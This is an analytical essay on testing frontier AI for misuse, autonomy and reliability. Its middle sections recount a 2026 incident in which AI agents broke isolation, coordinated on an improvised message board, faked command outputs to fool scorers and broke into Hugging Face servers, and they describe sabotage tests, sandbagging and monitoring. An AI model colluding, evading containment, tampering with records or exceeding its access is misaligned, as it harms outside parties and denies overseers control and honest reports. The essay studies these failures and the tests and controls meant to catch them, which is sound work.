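This argument works well for emails but less well for exploits. Far fewer people ask a model to break out of a hardened browser than ask for a persuasive email, so a company can ask them who they are. OpenAI does something like this with Daybreak Blue. The request doesn't contain the missing context, so OpenAI looks at the account instead. This will keep out many casual criminals, but not someone who steals a defender's account or uses a model with openly available weights.

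Narayanan and Kapoor also want testers to measure the balance between attack and defence in each field, since the same ability can help both sides. This is a good idea, but current misuse tests mostly leave it out. OpenAI's September announcement reports how well Astra finds and exploits flaws, but gives no figure for how much faster defenders could repair them. One hint comes from a challenge run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which AI systems found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software and produced 11 patches, according to CSIS.

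The same AI model can shorten one defender's exposure to attack and lengthen another's, so the balance would need measuring separately for different defenders. Suppose, as an invented example, that attackers normally take 10 days to exploit a newly discovered flaw. A browser company takes 20 days to write a fix, which reaches users 2 days later, so users are exposed for 12 days. With AI, the attackers need 1 day and the company needs 3, which cuts users' exposure to 4 days. A hospital uses old software whose maker doesn't use AI. The fix still takes 20 days and the hospital still takes another 30 to install it, so faster attackers lengthen its exposure from 40 days to 49.

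The journalist Derek Thompson accepts much of Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the economy but not their view of safety. In his essay, as they summarise it in a reply also written for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Thompson points to cyber and biological risks and argues that AI differs from earlier technologies because its dangers surprise even its developers. He thinks this justifies "extraordinary" government action, including limits on what companies may release.

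Kapoor and Narayanan reply that an intervention is more extraordinary the more it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens those who wouldn't be responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. They rate early government access to models, which was then only a rumour, fairly low by these criteria and think it could give defenders useful time. The June directive would score high on all three. According to Anthropic, nobody had shown any harm, the order cut off the company and its customers, and it arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon with no public process.

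Kapoor and Narayanan's main practical objection is that restriction doesn't last. Nuclear controls depend on enriched uranium being hard to get, and AI has no equivalent bottleneck. They estimate that openly available models are at most a few months behind the best closed ones. They would instead fund resilience: helping schools, hospitals and power grids find their own flaws, paying bounties to people who report them, and improving the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. As a precedent, they cite automated tools that have long found software flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone could download these tools, but they mainly helped defenders. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that such transitions are painful, and that attackers don't have to wait for the slow organisational changes that delay AI's economic effects.

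How useful a few months are depends on what defenders can do with them. In cybersecurity, a browser maker with early access to a model like Astra could fix the flaws it finds before criminals have anything comparable, so a short restriction and a programme of repairs support each other. In biology, a few months would help much less, because new vaccines and monitoring take longer to put in place than software fixes. Resilience is slower to build as a result, which also makes a failure of restriction more serious. Thompson's case for restricting release therefore seems stronger for biology than for hacking, even though the evidence that models help attackers is currently much stronger for hacking.

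Resilience measures also have to be in place before anyone can rely on them. An updated federal framework for screening DNA orders was due in August 2025 and, according to CSIS, was still unfinished a year later. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that resilience needs many agencies and legislators to cooperate, which the US government does badly, and that restricting a few companies is tempting because the executive branch can do it alone. That is a fair criticism of the government, but it also weakens their case against temporary restrictions, because a hospital that can't yet defend itself benefits from a delay even if bad policy left it vulnerable.

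### Novices, organised groups and states

Both February 2026 studies recruited novices. Zhang and colleagues say that Anthropic's internal trials for Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 did too, and that earlier uplift studies sometimes had only eight to ten participants. Relying on novices invites the complaint that misuse tests focus on lone amateurs and neglect the organised groups and states that are more likely to succeed. CSIS recommends separate tests of what novices, experts, organisations and states can do with and without a model.

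There are reasonable arguments for starting with novices. They far outnumber experts, so even a small change in their chance of success could matter. They are also easier to study because people with no laboratory experience are much alike, whereas two virologists may differ by twenty years of practice. Researchers could control for differences between experts by having each one do two matched tasks, one with AI and one without, in random order.

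But a test of novices gives a late warning, because someone who already knows what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer will probably benefit from a model well before an amateur does. CSIS describes work published in August 2026 in which researchers used specialised models to design thousands of candidate genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, then tested nearly 300 and got 16 that worked. This needed expert staff, custom models and a great deal of laboratory screening, so it is much better evidence of what a well-equipped laboratory can now do than of what an amateur could.

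The complaint is only partly right about the thresholds. Anthropic's second biological threshold covers such a group, with money and trained staff, and OpenAI's Critical threshold covers helping an expert. The tests are less developed than the thresholds. OpenAI's four Critical tests measure the model alone and don't compare experts working with it to experts working without it. Anthropic says in its policy that it can't yet specify which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed its thresholds. Companies have tried some written planning exercises with PhD biologists, but the largest public laboratory trial excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant experience.

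Anthropic's threshold also assumes attackers with far fewer resources than a major state. Its example is a programme with millions of dollars, chosen as realistic for actual attackers, while a national weapons programme could spend a thousand times as much. Anthropic's policy discusses states with that kind of money mainly in its recommendations for highly automated research, where Anthropic says developers should be able to show that even those states' users won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

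An uplift trial would be hard to design for such a state. Testers can't recruit a weapons programme, and CSIS notes that safe tests can't fully reproduce classified networks or military systems. Refusals also matter less, because a state that steals a model's weights can retrain the model not to refuse. It is then more useful to test the company's own security by hiring skilled attackers to try to steal the model.

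## Treating AI as an agent and testing its autonomy

The agent threat model covers harm that no person intends, whereas misuse tests start with a person or state that means to do harm. A customer asks for something ordinary, or a company runs a routine test, and the model causes harm by the way it pursues the task. It might take access that nobody gave it, falsify the record of its work, or resist its developer's attempts to correct it. In the worst case, people can't stop a system that is doing something disastrous. Testers therefore need to know how much a model can do alone and how it behaves when nobody has asked it to misbehave.

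### What the autonomy tests measure

The simplest autonomy test measures how long a task a model can finish by itself. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then runs the model on the same tasks. The model's "time horizon" is how long people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025, METR estimated that the best model's time horizon was about an hour and that the figure had been doubling roughly every seven months. At an 80% success rate, the same model's horizon was only about 15 minutes. These results go out of date quickly, and the test cannot measure the horizon of a model that finishes every task in the set.

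Tests of research automation give a model pieces of an AI researcher's job, such as making a training program run faster.

In a typical sabotage test, the model gets an ordinary job and a hidden one, such as slipping a flaw into the code it is writing, while a second model watches for anything suspicious. The testers asked for the sabotage, so this is a capability test. It measures whether the first model can finish both jobs without getting caught. Anthropic's sabotage threshold also depends on how much access and autonomy a model has. A company using that threshold has to examine the permissions it gives the model as well as the model itself, since a model with no access to the training code can't damage it.

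All of these tests rely on the model performing as well as it can. Testers look for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, by training the model further on the task and checking whether its score jumps. A large jump after a little training suggests that the model already had the ability. An unchanged score is weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability, because the extra training may have failed.

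Propensity tests count how often a model oversteps its instructions. One way to collect the evidence, described in METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025), is to read a model's chain of thought, the text it produces while working through a problem. METR found models cheating on its tests while acknowledging in that text that users wouldn't want them to. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR's 2026 *Frontier Risk Report* documented dozens of such incidents across all the major AI companies.

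OpenAI's April 2025 framework tracks self-improvement but leaves long-range autonomy, replication and sandbagging in its research tier. It sets no threshold for how often a model may overstep its instructions.

### How much faster research has to go

A model can meet Anthropic's threshold for automated research either by fully automating the work of strong research teams or by dramatically speeding up that work. For AI research, Anthropic treats a doubling of the pace of progress as dramatic.

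Doubling the pace means fitting two years of progress into one. If AI systems normally improve ninefold in a year on some measure, a year at double pace brings an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9), because the second year's gain multiplies the first.

A company could truthfully report that AI had doubled its researchers' output and still be well short of this threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that the normal ninefold yearly gain combines a threefold gain from better methods with a threefold gain from more computing power. If AI doubles the pace at which researchers improve their methods, and computing power grows as before, the yearly gain is 27-fold (9 × 3). To reach 81-fold, methods would have to improve three times as fast as usual.

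OpenAI's equivalent "Critical" level is higher still. A model can reach it by producing a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeping up that pace for several months. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator, and Anthropic's doubling is one too, because a company can confirm either only after research has accelerated. Tests for full automation can give earlier results, but a model might greatly speed up a laboratory's work before it can replace anyone there.

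### The break-in at Hugging Face

Important evidence about AI agents came from a test of cyber capabilities rather than autonomy. In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The model proves it has succeeded by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work to measure its models' full capabilities.

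OpenAI's technical report and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) both describe what followed at length. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, another AI safety group. They found that about 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an unreleased research model, which OpenAI calls a highly persistent internal model. Nearly all the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale. OpenAI says that Astra, the model it later rated Critical for hacking, was not involved.

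Warnings had been appearing for two months. On 8 May, during training, an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on files it couldn't open, and it tried to break through the limits on its environment. Four days later, another agent left a note where other agents might find it: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" More agents found such notes and added their own, eventually creating an improvised message board. Around 26 May, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using the board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access.

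On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July, agents overloaded an internal service and it went down. Investigators then found that the agents had taken control of it. OpenAI fixed the vulnerability, replaced the service and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the message board.

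The isolation failed again within about a day. On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible set up a new message board and asked for help. Over the next five days, roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours the agents had organised and worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so any of them could have submitted a correct answer without hacking its target. They didn't, because the paper describing the benchmark had led them to expect a scorer that would read their records and fail any agent that had cheated. Hundreds of agents began looking for ways to fool this scorer. One agent with a large budget became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Others acted as recruiters, persuading agents with little budget left to wreck their own runs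 so that the group could learn from the results.

The attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, grew out of this project. On 10 July one agent found working login credentials for the site and shared them. Early the next morning it got Hugging Face's servers to disclose private data, and by the afternoon another agent was running its own code there. About 700 agents took part, including more than 90% of the 533 already established on the board. By OpenAI's count, they ran code on 41 server workers in Hugging Face's live systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

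Many of the agents stopped at once early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators couldn't establish. Hugging Face, the victim, ended the attack on 13 July by shutting out the rest. OpenAI, the developer, didn't detect suspicious activity in its own network until 19 July, and in those six days agents broke further into its infrastructure.

### Why the agents attacked

OpenAI's report describes an attempt to steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to find out how the scorer worked, and hoped that Hugging Face held records of other ExploitGym runs. This second account is more convincing, because many agents had already decided that their tasks had no solution to steal. In both accounts, the agents were trying to get a passing score. Words like "wanted" and "decided" refer here to what the agents wrote in their chains of thought, which is the best available evidence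 of their motives but is incomplete.

Impossible tasks caused much of the damage. In OpenAI's tests, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. ExploitGym included impossible tasks unintentionally, because its creators couldn't always tell whether a flaw could be exploited.

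The incident matters even if the benchmark was faulty, because people often give AI systems impossible tasks, usually without knowing it. For example, somebody might ask an office assistant for a file that a colleague has deleted. The agent with the spreadsheet in May was in much the same position.

OpenAI traces part of the behaviour to training. When it reviewed old training runs, it found cases in which a model was rewarded after cheating or tampering with its environment, which made the behaviour more likely. Serious cases of unauthorised communication also rose sharply during one of the runs that produced the research model. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate through an official tool, and it believes they carried the habit over to unofficial channels. The outside investigators didn't check any of this, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how the behaviour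 arose.

The agents generally recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their instructions. They joined because it might help the group cheat and because they tended to help their "peers". At least one refused and described the activity as malicious, in a passage quoted in a reader's comment on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*. Copies of the same model with similar tasks can therefore behave differently, and a tester who watches only a few runs may easily miss the worst conduct.

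At least a fifth of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with the records of what they had done, and about 7% of the transcripts contain commands whose output an agent successfully faked. The fakes found were small trials. The agents were nearly always trying to fool an automated scorer rather than people. In a shorter post of the same name, Greenblatt (2026) gives a representative example of the worst exceptions, in which an agent submitted malicious code with a misleading description. Whether an agent meant to fool a scorer or a person is important for judging its motive, but less so for safety, because a person who relies on a falsified record is misled either way.

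A weakness of these findings is that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read most of the transcripts. Many ran to millions of tokens (word fragments), far too long for three people to read in six days. The investigators noticed that Sol often took the side of the agent it was reading about. They caught no lies but say they can't rule them out. OpenAI's and Hugging Face's records also support the basic sequence of events. The more detailed claims about motive depend more on Sol, though the investigators checked what they could by hand.

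### The wrong kind of test

ExploitGym measures hacking ability and doesn't score the conduct that caused the damage in July. Its measure of ability could also have been wrong, because OpenAI hadn't set up the check that the agents anticipated. The agents could have earned a perfect score by submitting the flags they had worked out, and the company might then have recorded cheating as hacking ability. The agents were trying to exaggerate their ability, while much of testers' concern is about models that hide it.

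The methods that make a good weapon test also made this one more dangerous. OpenAI switched off its filters and allowed some agents far more reasoning than its products do, and it found that agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they could work. It also launched tens of thousands of agents, many of which ran for days, so only one had to start a message board for the others to find it.

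OpenAI's monitoring also followed its threat model. It concentrated on models in internal use and on major training runs, which the company says it considered the riskiest work. Pachocki admitted that the escaped model wasn't monitored because the company had underestimated it. That was partly a failure to predict capability, which the test was meant to measure. If a company bases its monitoring on how capable it expects a model to be, it will monitor the models it underestimates too lightly.

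After the incident, OpenAI built the missing propensity test, which runs models on ExploitGym and measures how readily they attack infrastructure outside the task. In preliminary experiments, the rate of such attacks fell more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that customers get. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its production safeguards would have prevented the break-in.

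That helps customers, but it helps other companies whose systems OpenAI's tests can reach less, because a test of maximum hacking ability has to run without most of those safeguards. The hundredfold difference also makes any single propensity score hard to interpret. A result from the product is weak evidence of how the same model would behave in the laboratory, where it may have more freedom and more copies of itself to work with.

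Time horizons also leave out group behaviour, because they describe one agent working alone. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents together reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even if it ran for a long time. A company could therefore measure one agent's horizon accurately and still underestimate what a thousand of them would do together.

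### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's new monitoring system checks a model's internal activity at every token and passes anything worrying to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a flag. If the alert looks like a serious security breach, staff have another 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm, or they are expected to pause the work. On 11 July, more than 11 hours passed between the first disclosure of data from Hugging Face's servers and the first code running on them, so a system that met these targets would have left time to interrupt the attack. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing it covers. OpenAI now requires it for all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and evaluations that use tools, for models at Sol's level or above.

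OpenAI also announced on 18 August that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) dates most of the existing framework to 2023. The rewrite has arrived in pieces. On 28 September OpenAI said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a "safety case", an evidence-based argument of the kind that aviation and nuclear power use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes safeguards at the research, internal use and public release stages. It explains current practice rather than setting out a revised framework. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI now trains models without an internet connection and can stop a research model's output within 35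 seconds of an instruction to do so.

The old framework looked mainly at what a model could do and concentrated its controls around release. The new material starts earlier and gives more weight to how the model behaves. Britain's AISI has moved in the same direction. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026), which it published, describes risks as now emerging during development.

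Propensity tests also began to stop releases. On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). One covered staying within authorised limits, and the other how the model reported its own actions.

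*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the same model was expected to be much better at working without human help. If so, ability improved and conduct worsened from one version to the next, and a company that tested only for ability would have seen an improvement. OpenAI deserves credit for holding back a product on these grounds, especially because its published framework didn't require it to. But that framework sets no threshold for either evaluation, so outsiders can't tell what standard OpenAI applied or whether it will keep to it.

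The outside investigation was another departure. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt made three visits to OpenAI's premises between late July and mid-August. They began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, said these weren't enough, and eventually received about 1,300. The extra transcripts changed their understanding of the incident and led them to revise the report substantially. With only the first batch, they would have written a poorer account and might not have known it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, which GovAI published in September 2026, argues more generally that assessors inside a company can look more deeply at risks that depend on its internal systems and practices.

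OpenAI still controlled a good deal. It agreed on the seven questions with the investigators, could remove non-public information from their report, and kept the effectiveness of its safeguards and of its own investigation out of scope. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which METR valued at about $400,000. The investigators also admit that they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting. A commenter on LessWrong blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and asked for the kind of access that American air-crash investigators get. That seems a reasonable goal for serious incidents, but it would probably take a law, because companies are unlikely to volunteer for it.

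### Whether catastrophic misalignment is still speculative

In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor called catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk. They treated deception by models as an engineering problem, without denying that models sometimes deceive people. The July incident is the best evidence so far on whether that position is right. The table compares the incident with the steps by which a misaligned system might cause a catastrophe.

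| Step | What happened in July 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Agents break rules that they recognise | Yes, in large numbers |
| Agents cooperate without permission | Yes, about 1,200 of them |
| Agents seriously harm outsiders | Yes, at Hugging Face |
| Agents set out to deceive people | Rarely |
| Agents keep their access once people respond | No; Hugging Face shut them out |
| People die or permanently lose control | No |

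The first three steps have now been observed. A large group of agents organised itself to attack a stranger's servers over a test score, which a sceptic could have said a year earlier would never happen. The incident doesn't show the remaining steps. The agents were pursuing a score rather than power, and nothing in the investigation suggests that they meant to resist people in general. The investigation didn't cover whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances.

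The catastrophe is still speculative, but that has become a weaker reason to delay testing. Most of the behavior a propensity test would look for has already happened, and a company can study it without settling whether the final steps to catastrophe are possible.

Some evidence favours treating misalignment as an engineering problem. OpenAI identified specific causes, such as broken tasks and badly placed rewards, and ordinary product safeguards seem to have a large effect. However, faults that engineers fix usually stay fixed, but after OpenAI closed one hole on 5 and 6 July, agents had found another by 8 July. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve. Engineers therefore also have to change what the agents try to do, which is much harder to verify than a patch.

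One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". The evidence supports calling it a major warning shot, but the claim that it might be the last is a forecast. That forecast is more likely to come true if future models state their plans less openly in their chains of thought, because investigators could reconstruct this attack largely by reading the models' reasoning.

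### Ordinary mistakes and the people on duty

Tests for disobedience can miss an agent that obeys but makes mistakes. In the METR investigation, one of the Sol agents helping the investigators analyse transcripts missed a large amount of data while drawing a chart, and they didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Neither agent had to be misaligned to make these errors, and both would have passed a test for sabotage or overstepping. For most organisations that use agents, errors like these will be far more common than break-ins.

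Autonomy tests also don't assess the people around the model. OpenAI staff saw the message board in May, and on 27 June they had an alert, a correct diagnosis and the power to stop the run, but they let it continue. No model evaluation would have revealed that weakness, and better monitoring fixes it only if whoever receives the next alert responds differently. The requirement to pause unless staff can show that an alarm is false is useful because pausing no longer depends on somebody deciding that the danger is real.

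It is also unclear who at OpenAI was responsible for thinking about such risks. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July, the month of the attack. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists. California has since sued the company over the incident, so a court may examine decisions that the outside investigators had agreed not to assess.

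Companies could test this part of the system directly by staging a false escape without telling the on-call staff. They could then record how long it took someone to stop the run and whether the news reached a person with authority over the whole programme. OpenAI says it is automating simulated attacks on its research environment, which will show whether the barriers hold. A drill would show how its staff respond if the barriers fail.

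## Treating AI as infrastructure and testing for reliability

One of the agents helping METR's investigators left a large amount of data out of a chart, and the people checking its work eventually noticed. The infrastructure threat model covers what happens after people stop checking. An organisation adopts a system that works well and gradually gives up its alternatives: the staff who knew the old procedure leave, and nobody maintains the backup. Then the system fails, and the work either stops or continues with wrong results. This harm can occur without an attacker or a misaligned goal, so tests for dangerous abilities or sabotage would not predict it.

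Small failures of this kind have already happened. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists two systems that failed after looking capable in internal assessments: a New York City government chatbot that gave illegal business advice, and Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a live database despite instructions not to.

The damage from an error depends partly on whether a person checks the system's output before it takes effect. An agent that gets 90% of tasks right can be a useful coding assistant, because a programmer reads the code before using it. The same agent handling refunds unattended would get about one in ten wrong. Rabanser and colleagues therefore want reliability requirements to rise with autonomy. That seems right, but a system can become more autonomous in practice without anyone deciding that it should, because people who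 review a tool that is nearly always correct tend to stop reading closely.

### The measures

An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent fails on the same tasks every time or on different ones each day, or how much damage its failures do. Rabanser and colleagues used ideas from aviation, nuclear power and car manufacturing to define twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better. The table gives the main ones.

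| Measure | Question | Formula |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome consistency | Do repeated runs of a task end the same way? | Average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed |
| Resource consistency | Do repeated runs cost about the same? | e^(−v), where v is the average of standard deviation ÷ mean for cost, time and similar quantities |
| Robustness | Does accuracy survive changed conditions? | Accuracy under changed conditions ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
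| Calibration | Does stated confidence match the success rate? | 1 − average gap between confidence and accuracy, with tasks grouped by confidence |
| Discrimination | Is the agent more confident when it is right? | Share of success–failure pairs in which the success has the higher confidence |
| Brier score | How good are the confidence ratings overall? | 1 − average of (c − y)², where c is confidence and y is 1 for success or 0 for failure |
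| Safety | How often does the agent break rules, and how badly? | 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of violations) |

Suppose two agents each succeed in 60% of runs. The first always solves the same 60% of tasks and always fails the rest, so its outcome consistency is 1. The second succeeds in three out of five runs on every task, so its outcome consistency is only 0.04. A manager could give the first agent the tasks it can do and leave the rest to staff, but couldn't divide the work this way with the second. Other metrics measure whether an agent takes the same kinds of steps from run to run, and whether it takes them in the same order, which matters to anyone who has to audit its work.

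Testers measure robustness under three kinds of change. They introduce faults, such as a search that times out. They alter the environment, for instance by having a database return its fields in a different order. They also reword the instructions without changing the meaning. An agent whose accuracy drops from 80% to 60% under one of these changes scores 0.75.

An agent can have good calibration but poor discrimination, meaning that its confidence doesn't separate its right answers from its wrong ones. If it reports 80% confidence in every answer and is right 80% of the time, it is perfectly calibrated, but its user can't tell which answers are likely to be wrong. Its Brier score, which reflects both qualities, is 0.84 when subtracted from 1 so that higher is better.

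The safety score is the weakest of the measures. Rabanser and colleagues keep it out of their overall reliability score because averaging would hide rare disasters, but the safety score is itself an average. It weights low-severity violations at 0.25, medium ones at 0.5 and high ones at 1. An agent that commits a high-severity violation in 1% of tasks therefore scores 0.99, the same as one that commits a low-severity violation in 4% of tasks, though most banks would much prefer the second agent.

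### Recovery time and shared failure

The twelve metrics don't cover how long a failure lasts. Engineers usually measure this through availability, which is the average running time between failures divided by the sum of that time and the average repair time. A system that runs for 1,000 hours between failures is available 99.9% of the time if repairs take an hour, but only about 95% if they take 50 hours.

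This formula assumes somebody knows when the system has failed. A model that gives plausible wrong answers doesn't visibly stop, so repair may start late and include redoing past work. In the earlier example, an assistant that got 99.5% of steps right failed on about 190 maintenance orders a day. If nobody noticed for a week, staff would have to find about 1,330 bad orders among 14,000.

The metrics also don't cover what happens when many organisations rely on one model. If 1,000 hospitals each use an AI system that fails on 1% of days, and the failures are independent, about ten hospitals are affected on any given day and their neighbours can take some of the patients. If all 1,000 use a model that fails for everyone at once, there are no failures on 99 days out of 100, but every hospital is affected on the other day. The average failure rate is the same in both cases, and a test at any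 one hospital could not tell them apart.

Shared causes also weaken backups. Nuclear engineers often estimate this effect with a "beta factor", the share of a component's failures that also disable its backup. If each component fails with probability p, the chance of both failing is roughly βp + ((1 − β)p)². Two components that each fail 1% of the time, for unrelated reasons, fail together once in 10,000 uses. If a tenth of the failures have a shared cause, the components fail together about eleven times as often. When one copy of a model checks another copy's work, beta is probably much higher than a tenth, because both copies were trained on the same data and are likely to make the same mistakes.

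### What the 2026 study found

Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks, GAIA and part of τ-bench, to test 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. GAIA contains 165 general-assistant tasks that require web browsing, handling files and several steps of reasoning. In the part of τ-bench they used, the agent acts as an airline's customer service representative and can issue refunds or change bookings. Each agent attempted every task five times under normal conditions. In further tests, the researchers reworded each instruction five ways, altered data formats, and injected faults with a probability of 20%. Agents rated their own confidence after finishing, and a language model judged whether they had broken any rules.

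Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, while accuracy rose much more. The airline tasks showed moderate gains and GAIA showed hardly any. The individual measures moved quite differently:

- Outcome consistency stayed low for all the models. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, possibly because a larger model knows more ways to attempt a task.
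- Most models coped well with faults and changed formats, but many still did worse when somebody reworded the instruction.
- Calibration improved noticeably, especially in Claude models. Discrimination generally improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse than older ones.
- Violations became rarer in recent models. The most common kind was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

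The flat trend in consistency may be partly a result of the method. The researchers set temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero where they could. Reasoning models don't offer that setting, so those models ran with their defaults. Many of the newer models are reasoning models and may have had randomness that the older ones didn't, which would make progress look smaller than it was. But customers get those defaults too, so the low scores still reflect what they would experience.

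The airline test was also small. Earlier research had found errors in 24 of its 50 tasks, so the main results use the other 26. Removing the faulty tasks made nearly all the agents look more predictable, because a wrong answer key makes a confident, correct agent look overconfident. With 26 tasks and five runs of each, a failure that happens once in 1,000 runs would have an 88% chance of never appearing. The study therefore provides good evidence about everyday unreliability but little about the rare failures that worry infrastructure engineers most. The newest models it tested include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so its results may not hold for later models such as GPT-6 Astra.

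One objection to this work is that models will become reliable simply by becoming more capable. Rabanser and colleagues reply that this is true only at perfect accuracy, and that current models are far from it on realistic tasks. The objection is stronger than they allow, because by their own formula high accuracy guarantees a good deal of consistency. An agent with an average success rate of *a* has an outcome consistency of at least (2*a* − 1)², which is 0.04 at 60% accuracy and 0.81 at 95%. But 95% is far too low for a power station, and an agent that reaches it on a benchmark may still do badly when a customer phrases a request differently.

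### Who has to run the tests

In November 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security tried to divide responsibility for AI in power, water, transport and other essential services with its *Roles and Responsibilities Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The framework drew on an advisory board that included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google's parent company, an airline and an oil company. Baker McKenzie's *Setting the Standard* lists the five groups the framework addressed: cloud and computing providers, AI developers, infrastructure owners and operators, civil society, and the public sector.

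The framework lists failures of design and implementation among its main risks. But its recommendations for AI developers, as summarized in Biometric Update's *DHS releases framework for the use of AI in critical infrastructure*, are mostly to evaluate potentially dangerous capabilities, test security and build systems that are secure by design. Those are largely misuse tests. The framework also recommends monitoring performance and impact, which happens after a model is in service.

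The framework was always voluntary, and President Trump revoked the executive order behind its advisory board in January 2025. The framework is now mainly of historical interest, although operators can still follow its advice.

The EU's AI Act is stricter, requiring high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Providers must state the accuracy levels in the instructions for use and make the systems as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for instance with backups. High-risk systems include those used as safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. An assistant that only processes an electricity company's maintenance orders might not count as a safety component, even though its mistakes could eventually cause a power cut.

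These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them a few days beforehand. According to National Law Review, the date for stand-alone systems, including those in critical infrastructure, is now 2 December 2027. Systems built into regulated products such as machinery and medical devices have until 2 August 2028. The law firm CMS attributes the delay to late standards and guidance and to the slow creation of national authorities. That is a fair reason, because a company can't show that its system's accuracy is "appropriate" until someone defines the term. But the delay also gives organisations another 16 months to come to rely on systems that nobody has had to test in this way.

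Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the Act divides responsibilities between providers, who develop an AI system, and deployers, who use it. Providers have to test a high-risk system before selling it. Deployers have to follow the instructions, oversee the system and monitor how it performs. A software company that builds a grid-control product on a general-purpose model is normally the provider of the high-risk system. The lab that trained the model has to supply documentation, but it doesn't have to show that the model is reliable enough to help run a grid.

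Unreliability is almost absent from the release rules in the company frameworks that METR compared, and from the risks that California and the EU list for labs to assess. Labs may still test reliability for commercial reasons, since customers dislike tools that break, but they have no set rule for how a bad result affects a release.

It makes sense for the organisations that use AI to do much of this testing. The electricity company, for example, is the only one that knows which of its maintenance orders are dangerous to get wrong. But it can't see how the model behaves for other customers, so only the lab could notice that an update had caused the same error at 300 companies. The company may also have to repeat its tests whenever the lab updates the model. It would probably be best for labs to publish results for every release on how consistent the model is and how it handles rewording,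 as Rabanser and colleagues suggest, and for users to set minimum scores for their own purposes.

### Safety cases

Testing alone can't establish the level of safety that aviation requires. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. To show with 95% confidence that an aircraft meets this target, using flight tests alone, a manufacturer would need about three billion hours without a catastrophe, which would take one aircraft more than 340,000 years of continuous flying.

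Safety-critical industries combine tests with argument in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties a safety case to the use of a system in a given context. A nuclear operator might start from the claim that a reactor's cooling will almost never fail, then break it into smaller claims about each pump, the power supplies, staff training and the chance that one fire could disable several pumps at once. Each smaller claim needs its own evidence, such as test records or years of experience with the same type of pump. A reviewer can then challenge any step in the argument, which is much harder to do with a single benchmark score.

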